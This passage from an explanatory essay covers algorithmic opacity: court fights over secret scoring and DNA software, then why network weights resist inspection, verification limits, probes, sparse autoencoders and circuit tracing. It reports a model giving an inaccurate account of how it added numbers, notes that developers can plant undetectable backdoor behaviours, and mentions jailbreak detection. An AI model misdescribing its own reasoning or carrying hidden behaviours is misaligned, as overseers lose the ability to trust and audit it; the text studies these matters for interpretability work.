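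In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs. The following year, a county judge barred the department from using the algorithm because the department had adopted the new rule without proper public notice. That reason was unrelated to the software's errors, so an agency that gave proper notice could have introduced the same software with the same errors.

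### DNA-matching software

Crime scene evidence often contains DNA from several people. When analysts cannot separate each person's DNA by eye, they use software to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed DNA pattern if the suspect contributed to it, divided by the probability if an unrelated person did instead. Jurors hear this ratio, which is sometimes in the millions, but never see the modelling choices it depends on.

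New Jersey prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, against Corey Pickett, whom they charged over a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. His lawyers wanted independent experts to check whether the program did what its maker claimed. Cybergenetics offered to let the experts read the source code, about 170,000 lines, but only if they accepted $1 million in liability for any leak. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court held that the defence was entitled to look for faults in TrueAllele, though the court had not found any itself. It ordered access under an ordinary protective order, in which a judge sets the terms of confidentiality, and sent the case back for a hearing on whether the software was reliable. A federal court in Pennsylvania also ordered Cybergenetics to disclose its code, in *United States v. Ellis*.

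New York City's medical examiner's office wrote its own DNA analysis program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in more than 1,300 cases. For years, the office refused to let defence experts see the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to release it to the defence in *United States v. Johnson*. The expert Nathaniel Adams then discovered a function that the lab had left out of its published account of the method. The function dropped a tested site from the calculation when the DNA variants there were, taken together, very common in the population.

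FST multiplies the ratios from the separate sites, so leaving one out can change the result greatly. Suppose three sites give ratios of 50, 40 and 0.01, the third of which points away from the suspect. The product is 20 with that site and 2,000 without it. The lab defended the change as minor. In 2017 Caproni made the code public at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. Jeanna Matthews and colleagues then tested the lab's claim in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019), using samples from the lab's own validation study. The function took effect in 104 of 439 samples and skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not there. By then the city had replaced FST with another program.

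### nH Predict

The current dispute is over nH Predict, which estimates how long an elderly patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, began managing such care for the insurer UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and a subsidiary of the insurer's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Because the insurer and the software's owner now belong to the same group, UnitedHealth can't tell a court, as Houston could, that the software's secret workings belong to an outside company.

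In November 2023 the family of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used the nH Predict software in place of doctors to cut off care that its policies promised. Lokken was 91 and had fractured his leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article critical of the insurance industry in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth admits that it denied coverage and that the family appealed, but it denies that the software made the decision.

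UnitedHealth's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that draws on similar past patients' cases to estimate the length of stay, the intensity of therapy and the help a patient will need at home. The company says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They use the estimate to help decide when to review a patient's case, and they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians. Only the physicians can refuse coverage, and the company maintains that they do so without relying on nH Predict. Even if all of this is true, the estimate could still influence who loses coverage, because it helps determine when a reviewer starts asking whether a patient should leave.

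The "90% error rate" that social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that about 90% of denials were reversed on appeal and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 20 out of 10,000 patients would appeal and 18 would win, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower. A reversal also shows only that the denial was wrong, which doesn't establish that software issued it.

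The news site STAT reported that naviHealth managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. If the target applied to each patient, it would allow less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day projection, leaving physicians little real freedom to disagree. If it applied to the average across many patients, they would have more room. A US Senate investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

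In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its own contract, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The dismissal affected what evidence the patients could inspect. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on their requests on 9 March 2026 in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). She ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors. The company must also name the developers and the members of its internal AI Review Board, and hand over the board's papers on the tool and any projections of savings the company made when it bought naviHealth.

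The patients had also asked for the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict. UnitedHealth objected that this material was irrelevant and burdensome to produce. Elkins refused the request because she was not persuaded that the material was relevant to a claim for breach of contract, rather than to protect trade secrets. Emails and staff targets may well be better evidence than code of whether a physician or a program made the decision. But the patients could win the case without learning how the program arrived at 19 days or any other number.

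*The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 essay by the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone, presents the order as a model of graduated disclosure, in which particular parties get what they need and the code stays private. The order did have that result, but the patients wanted the code, and Elkins never weighed their need against the company's secrets. Cofone is more convincing on what should have been disclosed years earlier. An insurer can publish how often it denies care, how often patients appeal and how often they win without revealing any of its code. He also claims that the company resisted disclosure because it would have revealed what the system was really doing, which may be right, though no court has found it.

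The documents were due within three weeks. John Hilton, in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*, reported a first extension, and in May the court granted another, which the patients did not oppose. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking the court to let the case proceed on behalf of all affected members, and a trial-ready date of December 2027, though both dates may be pushed back.

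The parties have since been arguing about money. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients argue that members overpaid for insurance that did not include the human review they had been promised. On 1 September Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. Elkins also asked both sides to propose new deadlines. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, UnitedHealth denies all liability. Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over the same tool. By 4 September no court had decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage.

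### What inspection exposed

| System | Who made it, and who used it | What the challengers could examine | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Northpointe; Wisconsin judges | Answers and scores | The sentence stood; later reports carry warnings |
| EVAAS | SAS; Houston schools | Too little to verify a score | The district stopped dismissing teachers over unverifiable scores |
| Idaho budget formula | The state, for its own use | The formula and the data behind it | A judge held it unconstitutional |
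| Arkansas care algorithm | InterRAI and a software firm; the state | The rules and how the program applied them | A judge barred it for lack of public notice |
| TrueAllele | Cybergenetics; New Jersey prosecutors | Source code, in confidence | A hearing on reliability |
| FST | New York City's medical examiner, for its own use | Source code, later public | An expert found an undisclosed function |
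| nH Predict | naviHealth; UnitedHealthcare | Internal documents, without code or data | Undecided |

Inspection exposed specific faults in Idaho, Arkansas and New York, where people had written the rules by hand or fitted a formula small enough to read. Lawyers could explain each fault to a judge in a sentence or two. But reading the program was not enough to find all of them. The weights in Idaho's spreadsheet would have looked sensible on their own, because the fault was in the records officials had used to set them. In Arkansas, people found the errors by comparing what the program did with what its designers had intended.

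COMPAS and EVAAS both derived their numbers from data, but the people they scored could have learned different things by inspecting them. Loomis could have used COMPAS's weights to find out whether, and by how much, his sex changed his score. To find out whether the scale predicted anything for defendants in Wisconsin, he would also have needed records of who went on to reoffend. An expert with SAS's program and all the students' results could have rerun EVAAS and caught a clerical error, but a teacher would still have struggled to follow how thousands of other people's test scores had contributed to her own score.

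The filings don't show how nH Predict turns past cases into an estimate. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a database of about six million patients. If a model was trained on those records, there may be no line of code that explains Lokken's estimate. But an expert with the model and the data could enter his details again, change one at a time, and compare the projections with how long patients actually stayed. The expert could also check why the earlier stays had ended. If insurers had cut many of them short by refusing to pay, a model trained on them would predict short stays and look accurate.

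As far as the public record shows, none of these systems is a large neural network. The cases are good evidence about secrecy, but they provide much less evidence about models that people still can't understand after they are disclosed.

These court cases are also a poor guide to how often closed software goes wrong. Each one required someone who suspected the software, had enough at stake to sue and found a lawyer, usually through a union, a civil liberties group or legal aid. Programs that work well rarely end up in court, but so do faulty programs whose victims don't know they were used. Loomis knew about COMPAS because his score was in the report before the judge, whereas a borrower whose bank turns her down may never learn that a program scored her.

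## Why does reading the code or the weights not show the reasoning?

Inspection worked in Idaho, Arkansas and New York because people had written the rules by hand or fitted a small formula, so an expert could point to the part that was wrong. Nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. An inspector with full access to a neural network gets the program that runs it, the program that trained it, and the weights.

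### Two short programs and a long list of numbers

The program that runs a model loads the weights, takes the user's input and does the arithmetic. In 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published one called llama2.c, which runs Meta's Llama 2 models in about 700 lines of the programming language C. The program writes simple children's stories when it loads one small file of weights, and answers questions when it loads another file of 7 billion weights. A programmer could learn from the code exactly how the program multiplies and adds its numbers, but not why the larger model gave a particular answer, since the same code also produces the stories.

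The training program, which adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, is just as general. In Karpathy's nanoGPT, which can reproduce a small version of GPT-2, the training program is about 300 lines long and the model definition is about 300 more. Commercial versions are longer, partly because they spread the work over thousands of chips. An inspector can learn from the training program what counted as an error, which for a language model is usually giving a low probability to the word that actually came next. She cannot learn from it which patterns in the text the model came to rely on.

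Both programs are still worth reading, because the running program might discard part of the input, as the undisclosed function in New York's DNA software did, and the training program might penalise one kind of mistake more heavily than another. But this only shows how the system treats all inputs, or large groups of them. To find out why two loan applicants got different answers from the same network, the inspector has to examine the weights.

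### A network worked by hand

A very small network shows what she would be looking at. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, which are each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons, which are the units between the input and the output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

The expression max(0, …) means a neuron passes on its sum if the sum is positive and otherwise outputs 0. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

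| *a* | *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. The network has only seven numbers, so a person can work out how it does this. The first neuron counts the ones. The second is active only when both inputs are 1, and then it cancels the count. But no single number contains this explanation. All four weights on the inputs are 1, and the weight of −2 produces the right answer only because *h*₁ equals 2 when both inputs are 1.

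We can triple the weights going into the first neuron and divide the weight coming out of it by three without changing any of the outputs. The neuron becomes max(0, 3*a* + 3*b*), and the output formula becomes *h*₁/3 − 2*h*₂. When both inputs are 1, *h*₁ is 6 and *h*₂ is 1, so the output is 6/3 − 2 = 0, as before. The other three rows don't change either, because max(0, 3*z*) always equals 3 × max(0, *z*). Any positive number would work in place of three.

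So a single weight in this network has no fixed meaning. In the lending formula *S* = 3*m* − *y*, the applicant could see from the 3 that a missed payment counted three times as much as a year in her job. In this network, she could not interpret a 3 without also checking the weight on the other side of the neuron. Rescaling leaves the product of the two weights unchanged, so an inspector could study such combinations instead. This exact rescaling fails for the smoother functions that many language models use in place of ReLU, but similar rescalings usually work elsewhere in the model.

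A different network, output = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*), gives the same four answers by comparing the inputs instead of counting them. Nobody could tell the two networks apart from their outputs on zeros and ones, but if both inputs are 0.5, the first network gives 1 and the second gives 0. The weights determine which computation is taking place, so seeing them is useful, but only to someone who can work out what they do together.

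### From seven numbers to 671 billion

DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. Someone who read one per second without stopping would need about 21,000 years to finish. The model uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token it produces, but reading those once at the same speed would still take nearly 1,200 years, and an answer can run to thousands of tokens. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released later in 2025, has about a trillion weights.

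A computer can go through the whole file quickly, though, so the main difficulty is knowing what to look for. A programmer who writes lending software will usually name a quantity something like "missed_payments" and keep the steps that use it together. A file of weights identifies each number only by its position, such as the layer, row and column. In the small network, it was easy to see that the 1 and the −2 belonged together because there were few other combinations to try. Nothing in DeepSeek's file marks which of its billions of numbers an inspector should consider together to explain a given answer.

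### Burrell's two audits

Small models can be opaque too. In her 2016 paper on three causes of opacity, Jenna Burrell examined two systems that were tiny by today's standards. The first was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. A person explaining how to tell a 7 from an 8 would probably mention a horizontal bar, a diagonal stroke or a closed loop. Burrell displayed the weights of the hidden neurons as pictures and found that the network did not divide the task into parts like these.

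Training a model a second time on the same data normally produces different weights, because training usually starts from random numbers and many settings of the weights can perform the same task. So a correct account of one neuron may be useless for the next version of the same product. An auditor who spent months on the first network would have to start again after the vendor retrained it, even though customers might notice no difference.

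Burrell's second system, a spam filter, had no hidden neurons. It gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in an email, and classified the email as spam if the total was high enough. "Our" and "click" were among the highest-weighted words. "Nigeria" had a weight near zero, though many people would think of that word first when describing the scam in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune. People recognise the scam from its story, but the filter only added up the weights of words. When Burrell deleted small parts of an email, the filter classified it differently.

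For example, suppose the threshold is 1, and an email contains three words with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The total is 1.1, so the filter marks it as spam. Without the last word, the total is 0.9 and the email gets through, although its meaning may have barely changed.

Doran and colleagues count linear classifiers like this one as interpretable, and in their sense they are right, because anyone can add up the weights and see how the filter reached its total. Burrell warns that a short list of the most heavily weighted words gives an incomplete understanding at best and false reassurance at worst. That warning is a little harsh for such a simple filter, since the full list of weights is the whole mechanism, and a sender could use it to find out which words to remove. But the list doesn't show why "our" should count as a sign of spam. That depends on the emails the filter learned from,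 so even the complete mechanism may not contain a reason that a person would accept.

### Why one neuron can serve several features

Each weight in the spam filter belonged to a word, but the hidden neurons of a large network have no such labels. Researchers once hoped that each neuron would match a single feature, their term for a property of the input that the network represents, such as being the name of a city. Some do, but others are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing in response to many unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of computer code and proper names, depending on the context. Someone who sees this neuron fire does not know which of these caused it.

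One cause is a shortage of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network that represents more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, so some features have to share. Sharing works because few features are present at any one time. For example, a recipe for bread is unlikely to mention chess openings or tax law. This arrangement is called superposition. A small example has three features and two neurons, and the neurons' values may be negative in this example.

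| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| City name | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, the three rows are arrows of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart. To test for a feature, a later layer multiplies the values of the two neurons by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. If the text contains only a city name, the test for a city gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The tests for a date and for code both give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. So the network identifies the city name correctly, although it has fewer neurons than features.

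If a city name and a date appear together, their values add up to 0.5 for neuron 1 and 0.87 for neuron 2. The test for each feature then gives about 0.5, so the network still detects both, but more weakly. If all three features appear, the values cancel to zero and the network detects none of them. The scheme works well as long as the features seldom appear together. But neuron 1 is active in every row of the table, so the inspector has to look at both neurons together to see which feature is present. In a real network, the relevant combination may involve thousands of neurons. Researchers have since developed methods for finding such combinations.

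Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small artificial networks and found that polysemantic neurons formed in them. They noted that real networks have such neurons too. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they are more common in the later layers, while in language models they are very common in the first. They thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks, but they were much less sure about the geometric patterns in their toy models, so the triangle of arrows above is only an illustration.

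A larger network would not necessarily be easier to read, because a shortage of neurons is not the only cause. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that the random weights at the start of training can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features. The survey also describes experiments on toy models in which the features that did most to reduce errors each got their own dimension, while less important ones shared dimensions or were not represented. This is a problem for auditors, who often care about rare cases. A lending model may represent common kinds of applicant fairly cleanly and still mix up the features that matter for someone with an unusual work history.

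### Proving what a network will never do

An inspector who cannot follow a model's reasoning might settle for a guarantee about its output. In verification, engineers state a property, such as "the output never exceeds 1", and try to prove that it holds for every possible input.

The small network shows how such a proof works. Each hidden neuron is either off, giving 0, or on, passing its sum along. The second neuron cannot be on while the first is off, so there are three cases. If both are off, the output is 0. If only the first is on, then *a* + *b* is at most 1, and the output equals *a* + *b*. If both are on, then *a* + *b* is more than 1, and the output is 2 − *a* − *b*, which is less than 1. These cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, including fractions, so the output never exceeds 1.

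The number of possible cases doubles with each neuron. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with 45 prototype networks for a system that warns drones of possible collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits. They proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, here by running the network on an input that may violate the property. But nobody knows a method that finds a solution quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

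Katz and colleagues still proved several useful properties. Their method delays guessing whether a neuron is on or off until it has to, and discards combinations that cannot occur, like the fourth case above. Guessing the state of about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the rest. It took over five hours to prove that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another check took 11 hours and found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Earlier testing had put the collision system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations could have ruled out a fault in the cases between those tested.

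Verification tools have improved since then, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The largest network for which they list a size is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and DeepSeek R1 has nearly 5,000 times as many. The organisers set 18 questions about this classifier, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, but its inclusion in the contest does not mean that any tool could answer them. Rounding is also a problem, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform. In earlier years, the competition's allowance for rounding meant that two contradictory answers to the same question could both count as correct, so the organisers tightened the rules in 2026.

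Even a successful proof would not show why the network gave its answer, because a proof only confirms or refutes a claim that somebody already had in mind. This works for aircraft, where engineers can write the claim as inequalities about distance, speed and angle. It is hard to see how they would write "this chatbot never misleads a customer" in that form.

### Which explanations are hard to compute

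People affected by a decision usually want an explanation of their own case, not a guarantee about every case. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how much computing such explanations require. It compares three kinds of model with only yes-or-no inputs: linear models, which add up weights like the lending formula; decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, including decision trees; and neural networks with ReLU neurons.

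They considered four questions a rejected applicant might ask. What is the smallest number of my answers that would have to change for you to accept me? What is the smallest set of my answers that guarantees a rejection, whatever the others are? Does a given set of my answers guarantee a rejection? And if some of my answers are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance?

| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
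|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of answers that guarantees it | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check whether a proposed set guarantees it | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Count the ways to be accepted | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For all the other entries, no fast method is known that works in every case, and experts doubt there is one. A coNP-complete problem is the reverse of an NP-complete one, since a single counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than either. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and experts generally believe they are harder still.

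The first row is the easiest to explain. In a linear model, changing one answer moves the score by the same amount whatever the other answers are. A computer can therefore rank the changes to an applicant's answers by how much each would help, and make them in that order until the decision is reversed. In the small network above, changing *a* from 0 to 1 raises the output if *b* is 0 and lowers it if *b* is 1, so no such ranking exists. A computer could try combinations of changes instead, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 answers out of 100.

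Barceló and colleagues also show that networks can imitate any circuit made of "and", "or" and "not" gates. This lets them turn hard logic problems into questions about networks, so a method that quickly answered all such questions would also quickly solve the logic problems. They also find that, for a restricted type of network and given a further unproven assumption, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with six.

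These results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than simpler models, though not on every question. Finding the smallest set of answers that guarantees a decision is already NP-complete for decision trees, which are known for being easy to read. Counting the ways to be accepted is #P-complete for both linear models and networks. However, a computer can quickly find a good approximate count for a linear model, while under standard assumptions it cannot do so for networks in general.

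The measure also concerns computing time, not human understanding. Burrell's spam filter would still do well on the first three questions with a million words in its list, but nobody could keep a million weights in mind. Barceló and colleagues accept this. They present their work as a comparison between a formal measure and what people already believe about interpretability, which most definitions tie to human judgement.

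These theorems describe the worst case, so they don't show that ordinary networks are impossible to explain. If experts are right that no fast method solves every case of an NP-complete problem, every method will be slow on some networks, but those networks may be rare, and training may never produce them. Sudoku is NP-complete when the grid can be any size, yet people regularly solve the newspaper version. The search on the aircraft networks also needed far fewer guesses than the worst case allows. Large language models are hard to analyze for more practical reasons. They are thousands of times larger than the networks in the verification contest, and the properties people care about are hard to state mathematically.

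Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a model's developer can plant some behaviours that nobody could feasibly find. An inspector who distrusts the developer therefore has less reason to rely on ordinary cases.

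## How far can researchers decode a network's internal computation?

A model's activations are the values its neurons take while it processes an input, so unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. Anyone who has the weights can record these values. Because one neuron often responds to several features, researchers look for patterns across many neurons. They use probes to find one pattern, sparse autoencoders to find thousands or millions, and circuit tracing to work out how the patterns affect one another.

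### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model encodes that a request is harmful. She labels a few thousand requests as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. She then fits a weight *v* to each activation *h*, and a constant *b*, so that the sum

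score = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. The model itself doesn't change. If the score also sorts new requests correctly, the activations contain the information.

Probes take little compute, but the researcher has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, a probe might detect an applicant's sex in a lending model's activations, because job titles correlate with it, even if sex has no effect on the decision.

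### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to describe the first network's activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of them active at a time. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the result:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

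Here *h* is the list of activations, *f*ᵢ is the activity of feature *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the pattern across the neurons that represents this feature. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Training adjusts *e*, *b* and *d* to minimise

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature. The researcher chooses λ. If it is too low, too many features are active for anyone to understand the description, and if it is too high, the description leaves too much out.

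The earlier example of superposition, with three features sharing two neurons, shows what the penalty does. A city name and a date together gave activations of 0.5 and 0.87. The decoder can rebuild these activations exactly by setting city, date and code to 1, 1 and 0, or to 2, 2 and 1, because the three patterns cancel when added in equal amounts. The penalty is 2λ for the first setting and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which correctly leaves out computer code.

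Researchers name the features afterwards by reading passages of text in which each one is active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a single-layer language model. But in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues acknowledge that they have no gold-standard test of a dictionary's quality and use the training loss as a proxy.

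### Circuit tracing

A dictionary of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In a language model, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons called MLPs process it at each position. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an autoencoder's feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, so following it through an MLP layer produces an unmanageable diagram. They turned to transcoders, which also keep few features active but imitate the layer's computation by learning to predict its output from its input, instead of reproducing a single set of activations as an autoencoder does.

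Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a transcoder that covers all the MLP layers of a model at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. They trained it to minimise

loss = Σ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* · ‖*W*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ)

The first sum runs over the layers and compares each MLP's real output *y* with the prediction *ŷ*. The second runs over the features, where *a*ᵢ is a feature's activity, ‖*W*ᵢ‖ is the overall size of its outgoing weights, and *c* is a constant. Because tanh rises from zero and levels off at 1, the penalty is close to the number of active features. If the penalty left out the outgoing weights, the transcoder could lower it without changing the output by halving a feature's activity and doubling its outgoing weights.

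To explain one answer, the researchers run the prompt and substitute the transcoder's features for the MLP neurons. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and keep the original model's attention patterns. With these corrections, the modified model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The direct effect of an earlier feature *s* on a later feature *t* is then *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of its connection to *t*. For example, a "Texas" feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 0.8 to it.

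A computer calculates these contributions and discards the features and connections that hardly affect the answer. Ameisen and colleagues typically kept a tenth of the nodes and lost about a fifth of the explanation. The remaining diagram often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which people then label and group by hand.

The diagram describes the copy, so the researchers must test it on the original model. They suppress a group of features, or add features they found on another prompt, and let the rest of the computation run. If the diagram is right, the answer should change in the predicted way, and features on unrelated paths should stay about the same. If a "Texas" feature accompanied the answer without helping to cause it, changing the feature would not change the answer.

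These tests are persuasive but not conclusive, because they often require unnaturally strong interventions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activity to make a model give synonyms instead of antonyms. An intervention that strong might change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

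### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

In the traced diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then promoted "Austin". The researchers altered each group in turn:

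| Alteration | How the model completed the sentence |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | Sacramento |

The "California" features came from a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. The "Sacramento" answer is the strongest evidence for the two-step route, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together would be unlikely to give it. However, the diagram also included a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well.

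The definition of opacity by Doran and colleagues seems to require this kind of higher-level account. Lindsey and colleagues obtained a similar account of how a model answered a medical question, which is closer to the decisions people contest. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and asked for one more symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't name it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

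That was a textbook case. In another case, the model suggested asking a man with swollen ankles about chest pain, which is a good way to tell heart failure from a blocked artery. The researchers couldn't determine from the diagram whether the model had compared the two conditions.

### How the model added 36 and 59

People usually add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The network's traced computation instead used parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum and activated a feature for totals near 92. Another used only the last digits and activated a feature for numbers ending in 5. Together, these features indicated 95.

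Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends as if it had added 9 to 9. When they instead suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a final digit of 2. The experiments are stronger evidence that the paths are separate than they are for any exact account of how the model computes the digits.

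When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features they traced were the same as before and did not match this description. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations but learns to do them by a separate process. The reply made the system comprehensible in Doran and colleagues' sense, even though it misdescribed the mechanism.

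The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active where no one had asked for a sum, just before the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering implies a starting point of 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. Swapping in the feature for adding 9 to 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. Someone who saw only the output would probably have assumed that the model had memorized the date.

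### What tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight into how the model handled about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and believe that even in those they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, so the estimate may not hold for the questions customers ask.

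The method leaves out some of the computation by design. Error nodes stand for activity that no feature accounts for, and nobody can interpret them. Because the method holds attention fixed, it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Without the error nodes, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model matched that model's next-word prediction only half the time. The test used prompts on which the model was right but not very confident, so the match rate would probably have been higher on easier text.

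Even an exact match wouldn't prove that the transcoder and the model work the same way. The two small networks in the previous section gave the same answers on zeros and ones but computed them differently. The sparsity penalty may even make such a difference more likely, because collapsing a chain of steps into one can require fewer active features.

Tracing is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the diagrams takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each diagram explains a single token. At three hours per token, explaining every token of a 300-token reply separately would take 900 hours, though the total could be lower because neighbouring tokens would share part of their explanation and software could do some of the labelling. Researchers can therefore use tracing to answer a narrow question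 about one word in a reply, but not yet to explain replies to customers routinely.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly at the practical task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open-weight models. These included requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The researchers had expected a classifier that used a few meaningful features from the autoencoders to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better than an ordinary probe, which might rely on incidental patterns in its training examples.

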